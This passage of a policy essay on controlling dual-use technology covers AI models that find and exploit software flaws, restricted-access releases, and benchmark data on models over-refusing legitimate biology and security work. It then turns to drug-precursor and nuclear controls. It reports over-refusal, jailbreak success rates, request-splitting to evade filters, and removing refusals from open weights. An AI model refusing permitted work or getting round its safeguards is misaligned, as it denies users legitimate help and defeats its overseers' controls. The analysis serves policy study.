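In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at breaking into computers. When asked, it could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs, called exploits, that take advantage of them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

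*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for hacking. The paper attributes the model's hacking abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and says the same improvements made it much better at repairing flaws. This is plausible, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require working out how the program goes wrong. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The discovery let OpenBSD's developers protect their users, but an attacker who found the flaw first could have crashed those users' machines.

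A month earlier, the two skills had looked separable. Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The earlier gap probably existed because exploiting a flaw is harder than finding one, and it closed once the newer model was better at programming.

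Anthropic's account covers only its own model, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training. The training text presumably included a good deal of writing about computer security, and Carlini and colleagues do not report what would happen if Anthropic filtered it out. A filtered model might know fewer standard attack techniques, but it would also be less useful to people defending against them.

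Specialised training can also add to the danger. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, by training general models further for security work. A developer could skip that step, but the general model would still be formidable at hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that programming and cyber security skills advanced together in GPT-6 Astra, the general model from which OpenAI later made GPT-6 Cyber.

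### Separating users instead of knowledge

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had become the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber security in the company's safety framework. The company believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the public version would refuse prohibited cyber requests, while a small group of testers would have access for advanced security work. Other approved defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak.

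Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public and offered it first to selected companies and developers of widely used free software, so that they could repair important systems before other models matched its abilities. In April, The Decoder reported that only about 50 companies had access.

Under these arrangements, the ability stays in the model and the company decides who may use it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models with looser safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red offers specially trained models to people authorised to test whether an attack would work. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases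 GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that requests through its programming interface must by default come from approved networks, and that even vetted customers face limits on requests that could severely harm essential services.

The same approach could work in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts test questions into those a model should refuse for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should answer for anybody. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining this with filtering. A company could train a model without the dangerous facts, then connect it to a database of them when a trusted researcher logs in.

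Filtering by content cannot distinguish between two people who need the same fact for opposite reasons. Limiting access to approved users avoids this problem, but someone must then decide whom to trust. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, the attacker was a biodefence scientist who would have passed most checks. An outsider might also impersonate an approved user, or divide a project into small requests that each look innocent, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out.

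The public version also has to keep refusing prohibited requests when users try to trick it. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed to refuse about one in 12. The figure does not measure how often a real attacker would succeed, because OpenAI also runs separate programs that monitor conversations and can block them.

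All of this requires the company to keep control of the weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without logging in and can remove its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues, citing estimates from 2024, say that open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only six to 12 months. A restricted release may therefore give defenders only a short head start.

### When legitimate users are refused

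The companies' safeguards estimate whether a request is dangerous, and they are often wrong. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 earlier in 2026, it deliberately blocked it from answering almost all questions about biology. A separate AI system, called a classifier, checked each exchange and passed anything it flagged to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. People asking about their own symptoms or laboratory results could end up with the weaker model.

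Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision. The company had concluded that Fable 5 could substantially help somebody develop a biological weapon, and the company could not easily distinguish that work from medicine. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

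In August, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that reduced these switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. Fable 5 should now answer most everyday health questions itself. But it still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic admits that this makes it unusable for professional biology and drug development. The company has since started a programme that gives verified life scientists access to some of its models with looser safeguards.

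Other companies' models vary widely in how often they refuse. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests about designing proteins, arranged in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stays the same but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

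That range includes the riskier requests, so 94.6 per cent is not a rate of mistaken refusals. A cautious company might intend to refuse some of them, although a scientist looking for an antidote could have good reason to design a protein that binds to a toxin. Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, was the best at this but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent worse on that measure than earlier versions, without catching more of the risky requests.

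The software company LatchBio tested longer tasks, in which the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps by itself. For *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, specialists adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 that concealed a hazard. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and supporting software refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent for the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent for the hazardous ones.

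LatchBio attributes this to safeguards that react to words such as "pathogen" instead of to the biology. Its experts avoided obvious warning words when writing the hazardous tasks, so the test's design partly produced the result, though a competent attacker would avoid those words too. An outer filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40 per cent of routine tasks before the model had considered them, and the model itself refused only another 4 per cent. Better judgement might therefore reduce both kinds of error, but the models' own judgement was also poor. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected fewer than one in five of the hazardous tasks when LatchBio asked them to assess the tasks instead of performing them.

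LatchBio and the company where Weidener and colleagues work would probably both benefit from fewer refusals, but their findings fit Anthropic's own description of what it did to biologists.

The evidence on security researchers is thinner. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no figure. OpenAI's answer in August was the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, which responded to 95 per cent of advanced security requests in testing. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. They might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security, or an agent that had been running for a long time. OpenAI says it will keep adjusting the safeguards and expand access through Daybreak.

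So far, these refusals have done much less harm than closing a field would, because a biologist refused by one model can use a weaker model or a competitor's, or do the work without AI. But an attacker can switch too. At least one of the models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused almost nothing, so a strict company protects the public only to the extent that its model is more capable than the permissive ones.

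### Banning the combination

A dangerous model still exists when its release is restricted. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that developers should not build the most dangerous kind of model at all. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by three properties: high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability), and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system counts as full AGI when it has all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

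Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, because this combination makes humans so effective and would let machines replace them or escape their control. A program that predicts protein shapes may be brilliant at that task and useless at everything else. A chatbot can discuss almost any subject, but a person can supervise each answer. Aguirre calls systems that lack at least one of the three properties "Tool AI", and believes they could transform medicine and science without creating the same danger. He would make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems with all three properties and give more limited systems legal protection. He would also cap the computing power that AI may use, a limit that depends on control of chips.

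If tools can deliver most of the benefits, the ban would be well targeted and would give up few of them. But it would do little to stop people from misusing tools. For example, the drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues used to generate toxic molecules was neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre accepts that tools have risks and thinks societies can govern these as they govern the risks of other powerful technologies. For chemical and biological weapons, that still means relying on filters, vetting and refusals.

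A further objection is that people can assemble tools into agents. Hickey notes that developers already connect language models to specialised software, such as the calculation program Wolfram|Alpha. Someone could take a model that only answers questions, let it run programs, feed the results back to it and tell it to continue. Anthropic's setup for using Mythos Preview to find flaws in code was not much more elaborate. The researchers put the model on an isolated computer with the code, gave it a tool for running programs, and asked it in a paragraph to find a flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy checked the reports. The ban might therefore have to cover what users build as well as what companies sell. Aguirre himself expects people to combine tools into larger systems, provided that humans keep overseeing them, but a user could quite easily remove the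 human.

But assembly cannot supply all of the autonomy, because the model itself has to pursue a long task without losing track of it. Anthropic had used the same simple arrangement in its earlier searches for flaws, yet Opus 4.6 almost never developed an exploit by itself. A regulator could test new models in a standard setup and ban those that complete sufficiently long and varied tasks unaided. It would still have to choose a threshold on each of three continuous scales. Aguirre's definition of full AGI sets that threshold at top human performance, but a model somewhat below it could already do great harm.

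Autonomy is also useful in ordinary work. A programmer who wants a bug fixed by morning needs a model that can work through the night, just as the engineers who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit did. Instead of measuring autonomy, a law could use a test of purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and forbid deliberate attempts to combine all three properties. But a company could truthfully say it only wanted to build a better programming assistant, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that this aim alone can produce a dangerous ability nobody intended.

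## Why narrow bans leak

People get around a narrow ban in four main ways. They can hide prohibited work among similar legal work, as Biopreparat did behind its pharmaceutical projects. They can substitute something the ban does not list, such as the Novichok agents, which were not on any schedule until 2019. They can move to a country that lacks the ban or does not enforce it. They can also do all the preparation lawfully, then take the one illegal step too quickly for anyone to respond. Each method needs a different remedy, since better detection of disguised laboratories won't help with a laboratory that has moved abroad.

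### Hiding among legal activity

Suppose a country has 10,000 biology laboratories, and ten of them are breaking a ban on weapons work. Inspectors visit all 10,000 with a test that detects 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent laboratories. They can expect to flag nine of the ten violators and about 500 of the 9,990 innocent laboratories. Only nine of the roughly 509 suspects (1.8 per cent) are guilty.

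Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer for any set of numbers. Let p be the share of sites in violation, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Guilty sites that the test flags make up ps of the total, and innocent sites that it flags make up (1 − p)f. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is therefore:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

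In the example, p is 0.001, s is 0.9 and f is 0.05. Most flagged laboratories are innocent mainly because p is so low. If half the laboratories were guilty, about 95 per cent of those flagged by the same test would be guilty. A ban that deters violators can therefore make its flags less reliable. If fear of inspection persuaded nine of the ten violators to stop, the test would still flag about 500 innocent laboratories, and the chance that any one flagged laboratory was guilty would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Low distinguishability reduces s, raises f, or both, because inspectors who can't easily tell the two kinds of work apart will miss more violators or accuse more innocent laboratories.

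American agencies that use lie detectors to look for spies have the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies, and assumes a more accurate test than the polygraph is likely to be. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Requiring stronger signs of deception reduces that number to 39, but then eight of the ten spies pass.

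To succeed, an enforcer must catch every violator. If it has a 90 per cent chance of catching each of ten laboratories, and each detection is independent, its chance of catching all ten is about 35 per cent. But detections may well be correlated, since violators can copy one another's methods. In the extreme case, where all ten use the same disguise and inspectors either see through it or don't, the chance of catching all of them rises to 90 per cent, but the chance of missing every one is 10 per cent.

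The table shows how repeated inspections and better tests change these results. It assumes independent detections throughout.

| Procedure | Sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are guilty | Chance of catching all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection of every site | 509 | 1.8% | 35% |
| Second inspection of the flagged sites, where both results must be positive | 33 | 24% | 12% |
| Two inspections of every site, where one positive result is enough | 984 | 1.0% | 90% |
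| One inspection, with false alarms cut from 5% to 0.5% | 59 | 15% | 35% |
| One inspection, with detection raised from 90% to 99% | 509 | 1.9% | 90% |
| One inspection, with both improvements | 60 | 17% | 90% |

Checking suspects a second time clears most of the innocent ones but gives every violator another chance to escape. Counting a positive result from either of two visits catches more violators but also flags more of the innocent. Only a better test reduces both kinds of error, and even a test improved in both ways would leave inspectors with five innocent suspects for every guilty one.

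A second visit also helps only if it can reveal something new. A vaccine laboratory that looks suspicious because it has large growth vessels will look just as suspicious next month. The National Research Council points out that doctors who screen for a rare disease can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but polygraph examiners have no such test. UNSCOM found a more accurate test in Iraq when it stopped studying the equipment at Al Hakam and asked foreign suppliers what they had sold.

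Following up false alarms takes inspectors' time and harms the people they wrongly suspect. Håvard Rustad Markussen's *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a Norwegian professor who let four Iranian doctoral students use a scanning electron microscope. These microscopes are standard laboratory equipment, but Norwegian law classes them as dual use because they can also help with nuclear weapons work. The authorities arrested the professor in December 2019 for sharing knowledge without an export licence, and a district court sentenced him to eight months in prison. A higher court acquitted him because the work was basic research using publicly available knowledge. By then the case had lasted four years and ended his academic career.

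Markussen says Norwegian universities responded by controlling foreign collaboration more strictly than the law requires, even after the acquittal. One research centre stopped hiring from Iran, China and Russia. Markussen wants to abolish the dual-use label, so he has reason to emphasise the harm it does. But the universities' caution makes sense, because they could be prosecuted for a missing licence and lose much less by turning away a good researcher. A narrow ban can therefore suppress much lawful work even if no government widens it.

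### Removing the innocent background

Suppose the government closes all 9,990 lawful laboratories. The test has almost nothing innocent left to flag, so f falls nearly to zero. The formula then gives a figure close to 100 per cent, however rare violators are. An inspector who finds a working laboratory no longer has to work out what it is for, because running one is illegal. This is the main attraction of a total ban for an enforcer, and the best reason to believe premise 4.

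How strongly a failed polygraph test suggests deception depends on how many of the people tested are innocent. The National Research Council calculates that when police already think a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, someone who fails a particular polygraph test has an 81 per cent chance of being deceptive. If an agency gives the same test to a workforce with one spy per thousand, the chance is 0.4 per cent. Police have to investigate to narrow the field to serious suspects, whereas a total ban narrows it by removing innocent explanations.

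Governments can get some of this benefit by confining lawful activity instead of abolishing it. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty confined intermediate-range missiles to deployment areas, support facilities and transit between sites until they were destroyed. An inspector who found one elsewhere would have had evidence of a violation, even though owning the missile was still legal. The treaty also restricted certain research rockets to fixed, above-ground launchers at declared test sites, which kept them from looking like weapons ready for use.

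Once the two sides had destroyed these missiles, the INF Treaty totally banned a whole class of weapon, but sightings did not settle whether Russia was violating it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how American officials raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile from 2013 onwards, and Russia repeatedly denied breaking the treaty. Talks in the treaty's own commission in November 2016 made no progress. Everyone agreed that the missile, known as the 9M729, existed, but the two sides disagreed about its range, which a Russian official insisted did not exceed 500 kilometres. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested letting American experts examine features such as the size of the missile's fuel tanks. The United States left the treaty in 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

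A sighting proves a violation only if observers can recognise what they are seeing. This would be easier under a ban on all laboratories than under a ban on missiles above a certain range, because a laboratory's function is easier to see than a missile's range. But officials would still have to decide whether a school chemistry room or a brewery counted as a laboratory, and such borderline cases would cause some false alarms.

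A sighting under a total ban also proves only that somebody has broken the ban, not that they are dangerous. In Bostrom's story, most people who hide batteries from the authorities want batteries, not bombs. If 500 harmless people defied a ban along with nine bomb-makers, the authorities would again have 509 suspects, though all of them would now have broken the law. The authorities would still have to investigate each case to find the bomb-makers, so the total ban saves them effort only if they are willing to punish everyone equally instead.

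Kurzweil's objection that broad bans drive work underground concerns the detection rate, s. Lawful users help keep that rate high because they keep invoices, notice strange orders and talk to inspectors, while people who are breaking the law themselves have reason to keep quiet. UNSCOM could not have traced Iraq's purchases if Iraq had bought from smugglers. Suppose, for illustration, that a total ban on laboratories reduced the detection rate from 90 to 30 per cent. Inspectors would know that any laboratory they found was illegal, but out of ten violators they would find three instead of nine. The total ban would have to stop eight or nine of the ten from operating at all to leave as few undetected as the narrow ban.

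It might do that, because the lawful suppliers and teachers that violators depend on would also be gone. Nobody has measured either effect for weapons work. But the calculation shows that the comparison depends partly on the enforcer's budget, since the narrow ban catches nine violators only if inspectors can afford to investigate all 509 suspects properly.

### Substitution and the 1995 drug crackdown

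Researchers cannot measure substitution directly in weapons programmes, which are too few and too secret, but they can measure it in illegal drug markets. In mid-1995 the American government disrupted the supply of the precursor chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its average purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people arrested by 55 per cent. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

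The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and drug arrests took longer, but all were close to their old levels within 18 months. Someone who looked only at prices would have underestimated how long the disruption lasted.

Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the initial success to a highly concentrated supply of inputs. They warn that it may be hard to repeat for drugs with more scattered sources, such as cocaine and heroin. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 such measures and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The effective ones, including the 1995 crackdown, removed a critical ingredient until traffickers found other suppliers or changed their methods. Many of the failures covered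 chemicals that producers did not use, or pharmacy sales that large producers did not need.

Controls on the ingredients of cocaine and heroin seem to have had longer-lasting effects than controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine. A 1989 American law reduced the supply of heroin for two to five years, whereas methamphetamine markets typically recovered within two years. Giommoni and colleagues think this is because methamphetamine producers can change ingredients and move their operations more easily. If so, enforcers should ask both how many suppliers an ingredient has and what producers could use in its place. The comparison depends on only one study of heroin and three of cocaine.

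One of the cocaine measures suggests that restricting the substitute too can work. The 1989 law also restricted a chemical used to make cocaine, and in the early 2000s American production and exports of a direct substitute for it surged. After the government restricted the substitute in 2006, cocaine prices doubled and the number of Americans who reported using the drug in the past month fell by 29 per cent, with little sign of recovery even seven or eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues think these effects are large enough that researchers should look for similar ones in other countries that import cocaine. Some chemists now design new precursors to avoid the lists, which would make that success harder to repeat.

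For weapons, a general-purpose criterion already covers unlisted ingredients, but customs officers and sales clerks still have to recognise these ingredients before they can ask about their intended use.

### Relocation

In the mid-2000s, many American states restricted sales of the cold medicines that small laboratories used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, estimate that these laws reduced the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36 per cent, but they found no evidence of a change in consumption. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that after Mississippi required a prescription for these medicines, the number of small laboratories fell but the price of methamphetamine did not change, and production may have shifted out of the state. A fall in the number of laboratories is therefore not enough to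 show that a ban worked.

The economists Freylejer and Orr attribute the fact that prices barely moved to extra imports from Mexico. According to Giommoni and colleagues' summary of their work, the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but these imports offset 62 to 83 per cent of the effect on prices.

The Czech Republic had a similar experience with methamphetamine. Petruželka and Barták's *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* explains that the ingredients are cheap and easy to find because pharmaceutical companies use them so widely. The government tightened its rules, but neither hospital admissions for methamphetamine poisoning nor arrests fell, probably because better-organised criminals took over the trade and bought their ingredients in neighbouring countries. A leaky ban can therefore remove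 the amateurs and leave the market to people who are harder to catch.

States that want weapons have also found ways around controls on supplies. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) reviewed attempts to control dangerous dual-use technologies during and after the Cold War in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*. They conclude that refusing to supply goods after the Cold War "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states, and encouraged some to develop the technology themselves. Cooperative arrangements, in which countries share technology under agreed rules and let others check how they use it, were weaker but lasted longer and worked better. The researchers doubt that denying access can work for a technology that is almost entirely software, because nothing physical has to cross a border.

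These findings suggest that a total ban in one country does not stop specialists from moving abroad, and may encourage them to leave by ending the lawful work that kept them at home. As von Neumann recognised, a ban would help only if it also covered the places they could move to.

### Lawful preparation and a quick final step

Someone who owns the right equipment for a lawful reason, and has practised with it, may be able to break a ban in weeks. The preparation takes longer and is easier to see, but it is legal, and the illegal work may be finished before an inspector arrives.

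Nuclear inspectors plan for this explicitly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its Safeguards Glossary compares conversion time, the time a state would need to turn its material into metal parts for a bomb, with detection time, the time inspectors have to notice a diversion. The estimates of conversion time assume that the state already has the facilities it needs, has tested its methods, and has made all the non-nuclear parts. Inspectors therefore have to visit often enough to catch a state that has only the conversion left to do.

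The glossary also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. Careful accounts can reveal protracted diversion even if inspectors come rarely. Abrupt diversion may be obvious on inspection, but someone has to inspect in time. The agency also sets goals for the probability of detecting a diversion and for the rate of false alarms. When advisers proposed figures for these in 1977, the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

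If the final step of the illegal work is short, inspectors can miss it even with a perfect test. Suppose they visit a plant every 26 weeks and the illegal work takes two weeks. If the violator starts on a random date, the chance that a visit falls within those two weeks is about 8 per cent. If the violator knows the schedule and starts the day after a visit, the chance is zero. For the chemical plants that OPCW inspectors visit about once in 32 years, the chance of a visit in any particular month is roughly one in 390.

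For AI models, the final step is very short. Someone can lawfully download an open-weight model and quickly train away its refusals, without a supplier or a building that an inspector could visit. An army's preparations for chemical warfare take much longer and are easier to notice.

An enforcer can respond by inspecting more often and unpredictably, or by banning some of the preparation. Banning preparation lengthens the illegal part of the work and gives inspectors more time to detect it, but lawful users may need each stage the ban covers. The extra time is a security reason to widen a ban even when inspectors can recognise a violation.

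### From drug markets to weapons

Drug producers and weapons makers both need ingredients that ordinary companies also buy, and both look for new sources when a government cuts off the old ones. The drug studies show that producers can switch sources within months, that a measure can succeed against the people it targets without reducing the harm, and that some ingredients are much harder to replace than others. These findings could all help officials draft export controls on weapons ingredients.

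How quickly drug markets recover is a poor guide to weapons, because a ban on a critical ingredient might last longer against small terrorist groups than against drug traffickers. Thousands of customers buy methamphetamine every day, so a shortage raises profits and attracts new suppliers. Nobody makes a similar living supplying terrorist groups with nerve agent, so a small group that loses its source may have no established trade to turn to. Its members may also lack the skill to change methods, as Aum's difficulties suggest.

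A state is in a stronger position than either. It has money, its own scientists and control of its own police, so a tripled price would hardly discourage it. It can also wait out an 18-month delay, which is short for a weapons programme that lasts for decades.

Researchers can count how many drug users are admitted to hospital each month, so they can tell whether a measure is working. Weapons violations are rare and secret, so a long period without an attack may mean that the ban is effective or that nobody has tried. Even the drug evidence is uncertain, because most of the studies come from the United States and about a quarter of them had a high risk that unrelated events affected the results.

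### Leaks that matter and leaks that do not

The harm from drugs adds up over many users, so preventing some of the use prevents some of the harm. If drug use falls by half for a year, fewer people die that year, whatever happens afterwards. The same is true of many weapons. If ten groups each try to build a device that could kill 100 people, a ban that stops nine of them could save as many as 900 lives, and most people would call it a success even though one group evaded it.

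Some bans can do good without catching many violators. The National Research Council thinks lie-detector tests may deter spies and encourage confessions even though they detect few spies by themselves, because these effects depend on what people believe about the test. Inspections may deter governments in the same way. But officials who believe in the test may relax other precautions. Deterrence also does not work on the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who do not care whether they are caught.

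Partial success is worth much less in a case like Bostrom's pandemic, where one violation could kill billions. With ten violators and a detection rate of 90 per cent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 65 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching all ten, inspectors would need a detection rate of about 99.9 per cent. Reducing the number of people who try would also help, since a detection rate of 99 per cent would be enough if only one person tried.

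The value of delay depends on whether scientists can develop a defence in the meantime. Suppose a ban has a 1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically each year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one failure is about 40 per cent, which few people would accept. But if scientists could develop a reliable defence in ten years, the ban would need to hold only until then, and the chance of failure would be about 10 per cent. Unlike drug enforcers, those enforcing this ban could not try again after a failure.

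## Two chokepoints that have held: fissile material and smallpox virus

Methamphetamine producers recovered within 18 months from the 1995 crackdown on an ingredient they used, but in 80 years nobody has found a way to make a nuclear bomb without fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose atoms split in a chain reaction. How long a control lasts must therefore depend partly on the ingredient it targets.

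An ideal chokepoint meets five conditions. It is indispensable, so nobody can do the dangerous work without it. It is hard to replace, so it is likely to stay indispensable. It is scarce, so the enforcer has only a few places to watch. It is detectable, so the enforcer can tell when somebody has it or is making it. It has little value to other users, so guarding it does them little harm and smugglers have little lawful trade to hide in.

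Fissile material and smallpox virus come much closer to being ideal chokepoints than the glass in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, which is indispensable to the weapon but is everywhere and used by everybody.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

Early in 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, how the world could control atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The State Department published their work that March as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), to start a public discussion rather than to announce a policy. It became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

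The consultants accepted something close to premise 1. They wrote that peaceful and military atomic development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". They also expected nations to evade a targeted ban if only inspectors enforced it. If nations could run any plant they liked and had only promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to check every stage from the mine to the weapon, and a single enrichment plant would need about 300 of them. They would also have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students.

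The consultants agreed unanimously that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security". They doubted that able people would want the dreary job of inspecting, and they thought inspectors would fall behind the technology because they could not look for processes they had never heard of. Most importantly, each nation would suspect its rivals of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat too.

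According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, some responsible people had suggested burying atomic energy and making further research illegal, as the entanglement argument might imply. The consultants rejected this, although few people had better reason to fear the bomb. They thought a total ban would take "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" and still fail, because people would not stop wanting to know more. It would also have deprived the world of a new source of power and of radioactive materials for medicine and research, which their scientific advisers thought more valuable than the power. For these reasons, the consultants denied premise 4.

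The consultants looked instead for steps that only a bomb-maker would have to take. Uranium was the obvious place to start because, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains, it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also be turned into an explosive, but only by using a fairly large amount of uranium. Rich deposits of both metals seemed to occur in few places, and industry had little use for either. The consultants remarked that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy came from clay or iron. Bostrom imagined roughly that situation 73 years later.

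*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, attached to the United Nations, should own and run all "intrinsically dangerous" work: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, operating small research reactors, and running large power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. The report estimated that a government that seized a power station's denatured fuel would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

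International ownership would also make the inspectors' work much easier. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the owner intends. If only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is illegal, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls its mere opening a "red light". Like a total ban, the rule would remove innocent explanations, but it would cover only a few steps, so physics research could continue.

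The consultants wanted the Authority to do research as well, partly to attract good scientists and partly to help its staff recognise new dangers. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to need repeated redrawing. A serious weakness of the plan was that a government could send soldiers to seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations so that no country would gain too much from a seizure. A seizure would still have given other countries a clear warning, but that warning would not have stopped the government responsible.

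### National ownership with inspections

Nobody ever tried the plan. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the United States to give up its weapons first and refused to surrender its veto. In its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946), the commission debating the proposals accepted that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel. The political dispute continued despite this technical agreement, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

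The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, set up a system close to the one that Lilienthal's consultants had said would fail. It leaves the dangerous steps under national control. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them for the time being. All other members promise not to acquire any and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

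The IAEA's main method is bookkeeping. Operators record the nuclear material that enters and leaves each plant, and inspectors check the records by taking measurements, sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. At the end of a period, a plant should hold its opening stock, plus what arrived, minus what left. If it holds less, the inspectors ask where the rest went. This accounting can reveal missing plutonium because plutonium, unlike bacteria, does not reproduce.

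The method is less reliable at large plants that process material in bulk, because no measurement is exact. If a plant handles 10,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, inspectors cannot tell from the books alone whether 100 kilograms are missing, so they also rely on seals and cameras.

Because relatively few plants handle nuclear material, IAEA inspectors can watch them closely. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that they spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 at over 1,400 facilities, or roughly ten days per facility. OPCW inspectors visit only about one in 25 of the chemical plants open to them each year.

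### Nine nuclear powers

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa also built a few bombs but dismantled them before joining the NPT. Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than Kennedy feared, though he was warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed and so had some reason to choose alarming numbers.

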